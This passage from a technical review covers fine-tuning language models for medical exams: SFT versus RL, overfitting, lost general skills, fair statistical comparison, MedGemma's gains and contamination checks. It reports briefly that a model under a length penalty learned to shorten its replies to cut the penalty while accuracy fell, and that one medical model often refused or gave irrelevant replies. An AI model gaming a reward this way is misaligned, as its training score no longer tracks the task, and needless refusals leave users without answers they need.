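Training on hard questions helped on MedXpertQA, especially for the larger model. On MedQA, training on random questions worked slightly better, so the small model's late jump there seems to come from more RL rather than from the choice of questions. The researchers tracked these test scores during training and compared each run's best score, which probably inflates all four results slightly.

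Neither model reaches 87% on MedQA. The 4B model scored 84.4%, with an interval of roughly 82.4% to 86.4%, so it falls short even after allowing for chance. Its teacher scored only 88.9%, and a model trained on a teacher's answers usually does somewhat worse than the teacher.

Vitabile and colleagues also applied all four stages to a different starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and its average score over seven medical tests rose from 28.4% to 52.2%. They report that generating the data took about 8,000 chip-hours, compared with 100 for SFT and 150 for RL.

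### Whether RL needs SFT first

HuatuoGPT-o1 supports doing SFT before RL. Chen, Cai and colleagues rewrote difficult examination questions without their options, so that a model could not guess a letter. GPT-4o attempted each question, and a second copy of GPT-4o compared its answer with the key. After a wrong answer, the first copy tried a new approach, went back to an earlier step, or checked and corrected its work. Once it answered correctly, it merged its attempts at that question, including the mistakes and corrections, into one long trace. The researchers used 20,000 traces for SFT and another 20,000 questions for RL.

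The 8-billion-parameter version's MedQA score rose from 58.7% to 69.0% with SFT and then to 72.6% with RL. RL helped most after SFT on long reasoning, adding an average of 3.6 points across several tests, compared with 2.6 after simple reasoning and 1.1 after short answers. Long traces may help RL because the model has already practised several ways of recovering from a mistake.

AlphaMed is the main evidence for training without a teacher's traces. *Beyond Distillation* (2025) describes training the model using only RL on 19,178 multiple-choice questions, with a reward for choosing the correct option. Both projects started from the same Llama 3.1 models.

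| Model | Medical training | MedQA, 8B | MedQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | SFT, then RL | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| AlphaMed | RL only | 76.2% | 87.5% |

AlphaMed's larger version passes the 87% expert score, though not the stricter target of 89%, so a model can reach that score without copying a teacher's medical reasoning. AlphaMed's lead of about four points does not prove that SFT did harm, because the two teams used different questions and tests. Meta had already trained these Llama models to follow instructions, so AlphaMed also does not show that RL would work equally well on a base model.

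Vitabile and colleagues compared MedPsy's first RL stage with and without the SFT stages. The scores are averages over MedQA, MedXpertQA and PubMedQA.

| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4B without medical SFT | 54.2% | 55.9% |
| 4B with medical SFT | 60.7% | 62.3% |

RL added about 1.7 points with or without SFT first, so the model that skipped SFT never caught up. This gain is much smaller than what AlphaMed appears to have gotten from RL alone, possibly because MedPsy's starting model had already learned to reason at length, which left RL less to improve. The SFT stages also trained MedPsy on millions of answers from a much larger model, and a short RL run could hardly match that.

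Fleming-R1, the model that wrote some of MedPsy's questions, was trained with several rounds of RL that returned to the questions it still got wrong. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 85.9% on MedQA in tests by Vitabile and colleagues. That score reflects all of its training, so it does not show how much SFT would raise or lower the result.

SFT can also make a model less flexible. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) compared RL with and without prior SFT on questions about medical images. Running SFT before RL gave better results on tests that matched the training data but worse results on several unfamiliar ones. If the same is true for text, a developer who trains on MedQA questions and compares the two methods only on MedQA could choose the one that does worse on unfamiliar questions.

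Preference training, such as DPO, is a simpler alternative to RL. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed the options from MedQA questions and had physicians grade the answers. SFT raised Llama 3 8B from 7% to 28%, and DPO raised it to 36%. A 7B Mistral model rose from 22% to 33% with SFT and to 40% with DPO. The rejected answers for DPO were wrong options from the original questions, so they took no extra work to produce. In HuatuoGPT-o1, DPO almost matched RL on MedQA (72.2% versus 72.6%) but did worse on harder tests.

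The evidence favours starting with SFT when the model is small and a much stronger teacher is available. RL alone is worth trying on a capable model that already reasons well.

### Overfitting and unstable training

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on new ones. The usual sign is a rising loss on the validation set. O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one, two, four and eight passes through 5,000 examples. In every case the validation loss was lowest after about two passes. By the eighth, it had risen by 40–120% on the harder tasks.

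The quality of the replies, as graded by another language model, did not fall when the loss got worse. The loss depends on the exact wording of the target, so a model can become worse at predicting that wording and still give a good answer. For examination questions, a developer should therefore check accuracy on validation questions as well as the loss.

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to stop training earlier. Savage and colleagues first trained for 1,000 steps, found where the validation error levelled off, then retrained for that many steps. Adding new data is better still, as O'Neill and colleagues found that one pass through 10,000 examples always gave a lower loss than two passes through 5,000.

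A learning rate that is too high makes the loss climb suddenly during training. In tests, this happened mainly with the larger models, and only at the highest rate tried. Reducing the rate gradually during the run made training much more stable.

### Loss of general skills

Medical training can weaken skills that the training data does not cover. MeditronFO's models lost up to 31 points on instruction following, and O'Neill and colleagues saw similar losses after training on business data. One Qwen3 8B model scored 78% on the IFEval test before fine-tuning, 73% after two passes through a customer-support dataset and 34% after eight. Training on one company's task also lowered scores on the other three tasks.

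A better overall score can hide a decline in a particular skill. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, MedPsy's 4B model rose from 42 to 58 overall, mainly because its replies were more complete and took more account of the patient's situation. But its score for following instructions fell from 58.5 to 53.4.

LoRA does not reliably prevent a model from losing existing abilities during fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA preserves more of a model's original knowledge than full fine-tuning does, but O'Neill and colleagues found that both methods reduced instruction following by similar amounts.

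Fewer passes through the data help more. Lowering the learning rate towards the end may help too. In a single comparison after eight passes, a model trained this way scored 39% on IFEval, compared with 15% for one trained at a constant rate. Replacing the standard AdamW optimiser with the newer Muon preserved about 9 more points on average, with no clear effect on the main task.

Developers can also mix general examples into the medical data. Chen, Cai and colleagues added 5,000 questions from non-medical subjects but did not measure how much this helped. Whatever the remedy, developers should run a general test such as IFEval before and after training, because a medical examination does not measure the loss of general abilities.

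### Broken formats and overlong reasoning

When a model doesn't follow the required format, a high share of its replies have no recognisable answer letter, as with OLMo before its medical training. When Vitabile and colleagues skipped SFT, the 4B model often failed to put its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Its average reward during RL levelled off at about 0.43, compared with 0.96 for the model trained with SFT first.

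SFT on correctly formatted examples usually fixes unreadable answers. In *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), LoRA fine-tuning raised the share of valid answers above 97% for every model. Developers should report the share of unreadable answers alongside the medical score.

Overlong reasoning slows a model down, and a reply that hits the length limit may never reach an answer. MedPsy's 4B starting model used about 4,050 tokens per MedQA question, while the finished model used about 810. Vitabile and colleagues measured these lengths with their simpler scoring program. To find out why the replies got shorter, they compared several versions of the first RL stage.

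| Version of the 4B model | Tokens per MedQA question |
|---|---|
| After SFT, before RL | 2,232 |
| RL that keeps the model close to its SFT version | 2,096 |
| RL without that restriction | 1,259 |
| RL without that restriction, plus a length penalty | 759 |

The length penalty rises linearly from 0 at 2,048 tokens to 1 at 4,096, so a correct answer with 3,072 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty lowered average accuracy by about one point, which is reasonable for a model running on a phone or laptop but perhaps not on a hospital server.

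A length penalty can also lower accuracy if the questions are too hard. In another experiment, the researchers skipped the easier RL stage and trained the 4B model only on questions it had failed in all five attempts. The model rarely earned a reward for a correct answer, but it could always reduce the penalty by writing less. Its replies became much shorter, while its average score fell from 61.7% near the start to 58.1% after 100 steps. The remedy is to begin with questions the model sometimes gets right and to monitor accuracy and length together.

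## Measuring what the medical training added

The gain from medical training is the trained model's score minus the starting model's. Both scores depend on how researchers run the test, so a careless comparison can show a false gain or hide a real one. Published estimates of the typical gain also differ, mainly because they cover different kinds of medical training.

### What a fair comparison needs

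The starting model used for comparison should be the exact version that the developer fine-tuned. Many open models come in both a base version and an instruction-tuned version. A medical model built from the base version may outscore that version just because it answers the question, so the developer should also compare the medical model with the instruction-tuned version.

Each model should have its own prompt, chosen by trying the same list of prompts on both models with validation questions and keeping the best one for each. A shared prompt could favor the medical model, because small changes in wording or layout affect models differently, and a developer who has worked with the medical model for weeks will probably pick a prompt that suits it.

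The same program should read both models' answers, and both models should have the same length limit. The researcher should also keep every answer, because the most sensitive test compares the models question by question.

### A worked example

Suppose a starting model gets 1,075 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions right (84.4%) and the fine-tuned version gets 1,105 right (86.8%), a gain of 30 questions, or 2.4 percentage points. These invented scores could come from the following answers.

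| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 1,015 | 60 |
| Starting model wrong | 90 | 108 |

On 1,123 questions the two models did equally well or equally badly, so those questions cannot show which is better. The evidence is in the other 150. If training had made no real difference, each of them would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With *b* questions gained and *c* lost,

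*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (90 − 60) / √150 ≈ 2.4

A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time.

Now suppose the researcher has only the two percentages and treats them as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.844 × 0.156 / 1,273 + 0.868 × 0.132 / 1,273) ≈ 0.0139

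and *z* is 0.0236 / 0.0139, or about 1.7, which is not significant. This calculation allows for the possibility that one model happened to get easier questions. That could not have happened here, because both models answered the same ones. The paired method gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 4.2 points for the gain, while the independent method gives −0.4 to 5.1.

The statistical significance of a score difference also depends on how many answers changed. If the fine-tuned model had gained 230 questions and lost 200, its score would still have risen by 2.4 points, but *z* would be only 1.4. Developers should therefore publish the gains and losses, or the answers themselves. Reading the 60 lost questions may also reveal a subject in which the training made the model worse.

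McNemar's test does not account for random variation between training runs, and two runs on the full MeditronFO dataset differed by 0.65 points on average. A researcher who makes twenty comparisons should also expect about one false positive at the 5% level.

### Ten older medical models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compares each of ten medical language models with the general model it was built from. The comparison used thirteen sets of medical-knowledge questions, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and eight sets based on clinical notes, with questions such as whether a patient's record shows diabetes or what a doctor's abbreviation means.

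They searched for the best prompt for each model separately. When the prompt included worked examples, they tried up to 110 combinations of layout and examples on validation questions. To judge each difference, they used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test of the same size from the original questions, allowing repeats. They calculated the gap between the two models on 10,000 such tests. The medical model won if the middle 95% of the gaps were all above zero, lost if they were all below zero, and tied otherwise.

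| Questions | How they used the models | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Prompt without examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Prompt with three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Both models fine-tuned | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | Prompt without examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Prompt with three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
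| Clinical notes | Both models fine-tuned | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

With prompting alone, the medical models lost more often than they won on both kinds of question. Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both models in each pair with LoRA, using the training questions of each dataset. After that, the medical models never lost on medical knowledge, but they scored only 1.6 points higher on average, which is about 20 more correct answers on a test the size of MedQA. On clinical notes, 68 of the 75 comparisons were ties.

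Some of the losses have more to do with answer format than with medicine. When the researchers restricted the models to the option letters, the medical models' loss rate on knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, about the same as their win rate. The medical model BioMedGPT lost on all eight sets of clinical questions when it could reply freely, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When it was restricted to the letters, it won on half of them.

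Prompt format can also make a medical model look better than it is. Clinical Camel, a medical version of Llama 2, beat its base model on seven of the eight clinical sets when the prompt contained no examples, but on none when it contained three. The base model had not learned to follow instructions, so the examples probably helped it more. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers could not fit examples into the prompt for the sets with the longest notes, where Clinical Camel's lead had been largest.

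Jeong and colleagues also show how much a careless comparison can exaggerate the benefit. They chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, gave the same prompt to its starting model, and counted any difference in score as a win or a loss. This raised the medical models' share of wins from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions when the prompt included no examples. On one set of questions, the best prompts for Clinical Camel and Llama 2 differed mainly in a trivial detail, whether the word "Question" had asterisks around it or hash marks in front.

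This is good evidence about continued pretraining, which most of the ten models had received, usually on published medical papers. It is much weaker evidence about supervised fine-tuning. The researchers left the three Med42 models out of the knowledge comparisons because those models had trained on examination questions. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in a pair, they measured what the earlier medical training added to fine-tuning rather than the effect of fine-tuning itself.

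The models are also old, built on early versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 from 2023 and 2024. The medical models built on Llama 3 tended to win less often after fine-tuning than those built on Llama 2, which suggests that the benefit was already shrinking. But that comparison used at most four knowledge datasets per model, so the trend is uncertain.

### Newer medical models

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Medmarks*. They tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, leaving out most older medical models because both they and the general models they were built on were so outdated. They compared six recent medical models with general counterparts.

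The main measure is a win rate, a weighted average of how often a model does better than the others across the benchmarks. It ranks models but does not show how many more questions a model answers correctly after medical training. These are the results on the 19 benchmarks that a program can score against a fixed answer.

| General model | Medical model | Win rate, general | Win rate, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
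| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | Baichuan-M3 | 60.3% | 59.8% |

The sixth model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, scored 37.6%, almost the same as the earlier MedGemma 4B.

The two Gemma pairs are the clearest evidence of what medical training added. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and Qwen2.5 is not, so general training in reasoning could explain much of the difference between their scores. A newer general model, Qwen3 30B, scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2 on the same benchmarks. For AntAngelMed, the text of Warner and colleagues' paper gives the 3.5-point gain shown above, but one of its tables gives a gain of only 0.2 points, with 48.7% for the general model and 48.9% for the medical one.

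Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its starting model, Qwen3 235B, on the scored benchmarks, but had a higher win rate (56.8% compared with 51.6%) on open-ended tasks judged by other language models. Its medical training may therefore have improved how it answers patients and discusses cases without improving its examination results.

Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark for all models, so their comparison doesn't meet the standard set by Jeong and colleagues. The two studies are still compatible, because Jeong and colleagues tested older models that had mostly been trained through continued pretraining on papers, while most of the newer medical models were trained with a stronger teacher, reinforcement learning or both.

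### MedGemma and Gemma

MedGemma is the best case to examine because Google reports scores for the medical and general models side by side. The figures below come from the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025). MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7% | 64.4% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
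| MedMCQA | 45.4% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 74.2% |
| PubMedQA | 68.4% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 11.6% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 25.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.6% | 39.1% | 67.5% | 60.2% |

On MedQA the larger model gained 12.8 points, about eight times the standard error even if the scores are treated as independent, so chance cannot explain the gain. The 3.4-point gain on PubMedQA amounts to only 17 questions and could be due to chance. A paired test might settle whether it was, but nobody outside Google can run one without the models' answers to each question.

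Part of MedGemma 27B's 12.8-point lead over Gemma may come from extra computation while answering. The report labels MedGemma's scores "with test-time scaling", but Gemma's scores have no such label. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested both models themselves, MedGemma still led by 10.5 points, so most of the gain seems to be real.

MedGemma 27B is therefore a clear example of medical training raising an open model from well below the 87% expert score to about level with it. It scored 87.7%, with an interval of roughly 85.9% to 89.5%, so it does not convincingly beat the expert score.

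Google did not continue pretraining for the text-only MedGemma 27B because, according to its report, Gemma's original pretraining data was already large and general enough. This fits the results from Jeong and colleagues, who found little benefit from further pretraining on medical papers. Google instead added the medical text in later stages, during distillation from a larger model and then reinforcement learning.

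Google seems to have repeated Gemma's own later training with medical data mixed in, rather than adding a stage to the finished Gemma model. If so, the two models differ in more than their medical data, and a better general teacher could have helped MedGemma too. This is probably not the main explanation, because a better general teacher should also have raised the MMLU-Pro scores, which fell by 4.5 points for the small model and 7.3 for the large one. The report calls the general losses minor, although the large model's drop from 67.5% to 60.2% could matter to a hospital that wants one model for many jobs.

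The advantage is much smaller on clinical notes than on examinations, as it was with the older models. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), MedGemma 27B scored 90.7% on EHRNoteQA, a set of 962 multiple-choice questions about real hospital discharge summaries. Gemma 3 27B scored 90.3%, a difference of about four questions. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model with less than a sixth as many parameters, scored 90.6%.

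### Why one model gets different scores

Published MedQA scores for MedGemma vary by more than many reported gains from medical training.

| Who reported the score | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrazzi and colleagues | 55.5% to 67.2% | Not tested |
| *MedGemma Technical Report* | 64.4% | 87.7% |
| *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* | 64.4% | 85.3% |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Not reported | 87.4% |
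| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 85.5% | 92.0% |

Comparing these scores with the two published for Gemma 3 27B, 74.9% and 76.9%, could give a gain of 8.4 to 17.1 points, depending on which scores are paired. Comparisons within one study avoid this ambiguity.

Some of the variation arises because Google released two versions of a model under the name MedGemma 27B, one that reads only text and one that also reads images. The text-only version scored 87.7%. The later report also gives "MedGemma 27B" scores for chest X-rays, so its 85.3% almost certainly comes from the version that reads images. Warner and colleagues also found that a Qwen3 model with image support did worse on medical text than a related text-only model.

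Prompt tuning is an unlikely reason for Nananukul and Kejriwal's higher scores. Google's researchers adjusted MedGemma's prompts by hand on training and validation questions, and they warn that changing a prompt sometimes had a significant effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal used one prompt for every model, which should have put MedGemma at a disadvantage.

The program that reads the answers can also change a score. In early tests, Warner and colleagues found that programs marked some correct answers wrong because the model had ignored the required format. Small models and medical models ignored the format most often. Their final program accepts the letter, the full text of the option or both, and ignores leftover reasoning. A strict program can hide a gain from medical training if the medical model formats its answers badly, or exaggerate the gain if the starting model does, as happened with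 OLMo.

Most models choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Google and Nananukul and Kejriwal both used zero for MedGemma, so random sampling does not explain their different results. At higher temperatures, a model can change some of its answers between runs. Vitabile and colleagues ran each test three times and averaged the scores. With averages, a bootstrap over the questions is easier to use than McNemar's test, which requires each answer to be either right or wrong.

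A limit on reply length can also lower a score. Warner and colleagues allowed replies of up to 32,000 tokens, and MedGemma 1.5 4B still reached the limit on about 2% of its attempts. A lower limit might cut off many more answers.

The order of the answer options affects models' scores. Warner and colleagues ran most multiple-choice tests three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. On M-ARC, a small test of flexible clinical reasoning, Grok 4's scores varied by 11 points, but by only 2 points when they repeated the test without shuffling. Small models tended to be more sensitive to order than large ones. Researchers can account for this by giving both models in a comparison the same shuffled versions of the test.

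Hosting is the most likely explanation for the highest MedGemma scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal used an outside service, and its version of MedGemma 4B answered about 269 more MedQA questions correctly than Google's version did. Even MedGemma 1.5 4B, which Google trained further and tested with prompts tuned for it, scored only 69.1%. The service may have run a different model or added something to the prompt. Another difference in testing could also be responsible, but none of those discussed here seems large enough.

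Some services compress a model's weights to save memory. This cannot explain an unusually high score, because compression tends to lower scores slightly. Warner and colleagues found almost no loss with weights stored in 8 bits and a small but consistent loss with 4 bits. Vitabile and colleagues found that their models' average score stayed within a point of the original at 4 bits but got much worse at about 3 bits. A comparison would still be unfair if only one of the two models were compressed.

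A developer can check a hosted model by downloading the weights and running a few dozen questions on both copies at temperature zero. Small numerical differences can change some of the wording, but the scores should be close.

### What predicts a gain

Weaker starting models usually gain more points. In Medmarks, Gemma 3 4B had the lowest win rate of the five starting models and gained the most, while Qwen3 235B had the highest and gained nothing. MedPsy's smaller model also gained about twice as many points on MedQA as its larger one.

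However, a weak model also has more mistakes to correct. MedGemma 27B gained slightly fewer points on MedQA than MedGemma 4B, but it made 51% fewer errors than its starting model, compared with 28% fewer for the smaller model. MedPsy's two models each made about half as many errors as their starting models. By this measure, weak models are not clearly easier to improve. MeditronFO's results with EuroLLM also showed that a low starting score does not guarantee a gain.

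The best current starting models have little left to gain on MedQA, because many of the questions they still get wrong may be flawed. A developer with an older model might gain more by replacing it than by training it further on medicine. Qwen3 VL 4B, which came out about half a year after Gemma 3, scored 76.8% on MedQA without medical specialisation, 7.7 points more than MedGemma 1.5 4B.

A much stronger teacher probably helps, although few experiments isolate its effect. The best available comparison is between MedGemma and MeditronFO, because both projects trained Gemma 3 27B on similar material, including real examination questions and about 200,000 synthetic ones. In the same tests, MedGemma gained 10.5 points on MedQA and MeditronFO gained 1.3.

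One difference is how much the student learned from its teacher. MeditronFO trained on the teacher's written answers. Google also used the teacher's probabilities, covering 256 possible tokens at each step in the method that the later report describes. For the woman with tingling feet, the teacher might give vitamin B12 a probability of 90%, folate 8% and lead almost nothing. The student then learns that folate is a reasonable second choice, which the written answer alone would not show. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

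Google also used reinforcement learning, and the MeditronFO team trained Gemma very gently, so the teacher may not account for the whole difference. AlphaMed showed that a teacher is not always necessary. The gap between teacher and student may matter more than the choice of teacher, which made little difference to MedPsy's examination scores. Even the best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested are less than three points ahead of a starting model that already scores 91.9% on MedQA.

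The best-supported predictor of improvement is training on questions that resemble the test. Google built the EHRQA dataset from artificial patient records, using 42 types of question. MedGemma 27B initially scored 86.3% on it, only 2.1 points more than Gemma. After reinforcement learning on EHRQA's training questions, it scored 93.6% on unseen records with the same types of question. MeditronFO's ablation also supports this.

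Some gains carry over to less familiar tests. Google used no MedXpertQA questions in training, yet MedGemma 27B scored 10 points higher than Gemma on that test. Despite the slight overlap between MedXpertQA and MedQA, the gain suggests that MedGemma learned more than the style of one examination.

Medical training probably helps more in languages that make up a small part of a general model's pretraining data, but there is little evidence on this. Preferred-MedLLM gained more from continued pretraining in Japanese than Meditron did in English, but its training data also resembled the test more closely, which could explain the difference just as well.

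MedGemma's gains on MedQA and MedMCQA were measured in English and may not carry over to an examination in another language, such as Spain's. Google lists nearly 400,000 text questions in MedGemma's training data but describes only 434 as coming from the Spanish residency examination. A hospital that works in a language other than English should compare the medical model with its starting model in that language before choosing one.

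## Checking what the score rests on

The score alone doesn't show whether MedGemma 27B gained more than ten points on MedQA because its training taught it medicine, because it got better at using clues in the answer options, or because the test questions were in its training data.

A model could use medical knowledge to answer the question about the woman with tingling feet, naming vitamin B12 before seeing the options. It might instead pick B because that is the longest and most specific option, or recall the letter because its training data included the question from the web. To tell these apart, researchers remove the options, look for signs of memorization, or change the question so that clues and memorized answers no longer help.

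### Taking away the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets and asked each model to write its own answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged each answer against the official one. The average score of the twelve main models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

| Model | MedQA with options | MedQA without options | Fall over all three datasets (points) |
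|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 94.7% | 76.5% | 23.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6% | 68.2% | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 69.1% | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 91.9% | 65.3% | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 55.2% | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 92.0% | 56.1% | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 85.5% | 43.1% | 40.0 |

Giving models the answer options hides differences between them. The two Qwen models and MedGemma 27B all score about 92% on MedQA with options, but without them Qwen 3.5 35B scores 9 to 10 points higher than the other two. The scores without options can't be compared with the 87% expert score, because the human candidates had options.

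Guessing explains part of the 31-point fall. A model that answered 50.9% of the questions correctly without options and guessed at random on the rest would score about 63% with four options, so guessing could account for 12 points. The other 19 could come from ruling out wrong options, recognizing the right answer when it is listed, or faults in the test without options.

One such fault is that some questions make no sense on their own. A MedMCQA question about a child's molar, for example, asks only which statement is true, so nobody could answer it without seeing the statements. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept these questions in. Scores fell by an average of 35.6 points on MedMCQA, compared with 28.7 on MedQA and 28.4 on MedBullets, whose questions usually describe a patient.

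People also do worse without options. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) paired multiple-choice questions with free-response versions. Without the options, the scores of three older models fell by an average of 39.4 points, and people's scores fell by 22.3. If the drop in people's scores shows how much harder free response is, that difficulty accounts for more than half of the models' drop. The remaining 17 points suggest that models depend on the options more than people do.

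Choosing suitable questions seems to reduce the fall in scores. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) removed the options only from questions that a reader could answer from the text alone. Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 63.1% on the original examinations and 42.7% on the open-ended questions, and Qwen 3.5 35B also fell by about 20 points. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, the same two models fell by 37 and 30 points. The comparison is rough, because the open-ended questions are only a small part of the Polish examinations and a different judge graded them. But it suggests that unsuitable questions caused a good part of the larger falls.

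### Checking the judge

Without answer options, the score also depends on the judge. If a model answered "vitamin B12 deficiency" in the sample case, a strict judge might reject the answer because it gives the right diagnosis but omits the antibodies in the official answer.

Nananukul and Kejriwal asked an independent expert to review 50 of the judge's decisions, half acceptances and half rejections. The expert agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. This is encouraging, but the expert was a veterinarian rather than a doctor, and saw the judge's decision and reasons before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The judge also accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the official option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong option, though these are the easiest cases.

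A larger check found more disagreement. Lasik and colleagues had medical experts grade 743 Polish-language answers without help from the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. In some, the answer was less specific than the official one or addressed a different but reasonable reading of the question. In others, it included an error in extra material the question hadn't asked for.

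If the judge's scores were off by a few points either way, the 31-point fall would remain, but the order of two models with similar scores could easily change.

### Why the medical models fell most

The two MedGemma models had the largest falls, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. Their evidence is weak. On MedBullets alone, Qwen 3.5 9B fell most, by 35.3 points, while MedGemma 4B fell by the average, 28.4. Nananukul and Kejriwal also did not test Gemma 3, MedGemma's starting model, so the large falls may have nothing to do with medical training.

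MedGemma's scores with answer options are also doubtful. MedGemma 4B's drop on MedQA is 42 points, but it is 21 points when measured from the 64.4% that Google reported.

The MedGemma models also wrote very little without the answer options. Counting the question itself, the larger one used about 180 tokens per question and the smaller one about 210, the lowest figures among the twelve models. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 990. The MedGemma models can hardly have reasoned in so few tokens, which may partly explain their low scores.

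Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the next largest fall, used about 5,700 tokens per question with options and about 530 without. It had used its reasoning mode in the multiple-choice test. Turning that mode off lowered its multiple-choice score by only about 3 points, but reasoning might help more when there are no options to choose from. A fair test would give each model the same chance to reason in both formats.

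### Rebuilding the question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that the models had memorized the questions. They showed each model only a question's four answer options and asked it to write the question. The judge then decided whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original. It did for 26.8% of the questions with Qwen 3.7 Plus, 17.9% with MedGemma 27B and 9.3% with Llama 3.1 8B.

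A model can often do this without having seen the question. Someone with medical training who saw only "too little folate", "antibodies that block vitamin B12", "slow bleeding" and "lead poisoning" would probably guess that the patient has anaemia. Two language-model reviewers looked at 120 successful attempts and found 107 that a model could have worked out from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. They found none with a distinctive detail that a model could only have produced from memory. But the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details, so such details were unlikely to appear anyway.

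Models scored 88.4% on the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 points. Memorization could explain this gap, but some questions may also be easier both to answer and to rebuild. To separate these explanations, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question. Models that rebuilt the question were no more likely to answer it correctly than models that did not. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from differences between the questions.

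The experiment suggests that memory explains only a limited part of the score. The average score was 82.3% on all the questions and 81.0% on those a model could not rebuild, so leaving out the rebuilt questions lowers the average by only 1.3 points. The drop would be much larger if the score depended heavily on recalling the rebuilt questions.

But a model may have seen a question even if it fails to rebuild it. In a question bank the answer comes after the question, so a model could learn to produce the answer from the case without being able to reconstruct the case from the options. The experiment would miss questions remembered this way.

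### Other tests for contamination

When the training data is public, a researcher can search it for test questions, but finding one does not show that the model has memorized it.

If the training data is private, a researcher can test for memorisation by giving the model the first half of a question and asking for the rest. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 180 questions, with and without naming the dataset. The name might help a model recall wording it had memorised, but it made almost no difference. On a 0 to 100 scale of how closely the wording matched, the average was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Nearly exact completions were rare, with 10 in 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 in 2,160 without it. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but a model could still have memorised the answer to a question it cannot complete.

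Open weights allow more sensitive tests, because the researcher can see the probability the model assigns to every token. One method looks at the least probable tokens in a passage. Text the model was trained on many times usually contains fewer surprising words than new text. Another method compares the probability of a whole test in its published order with its probability in shuffled orders. If the model was never trained on the file, the published order should not be systematically more probable. Nananukul and Kejriwal could not use such methods because the outside services did not provide the probabilities. A developer who has the weights could run them on both the starting model and the fine-tuned one to see whether medical training increased the signs of memorization.

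Lasik and colleagues tested for contamination with a quiz in which a model has to pick out the original wording of a question from altered versions. They used questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of the Polish final examinations for doctors and dentists. For MedGemma 27B, the estimated contamination was 6.6–15.5% for 2015 and 4.7–9.5% for 2026. Google released MedGemma in May 2025, so its training data cannot include the 2026 papers, although the examiners may have reused older questions. The 2026 estimate is therefore a rough measure of the quiz's false-positive rate. Contamination in the older papers would have to be well above that level to be distinguishable from false positives.

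The most convincing check is to test the model on an examination that candidates sat after its release, such as the Spanish residency examination. The examination may still reuse old questions. It may also be easier or harder than MedQA, so the model's score is most informative when compared with the scores of real candidates. Newly written questions also postdate the model, but their difficulty is harder to judge without human scores.

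### Replacing the right answer

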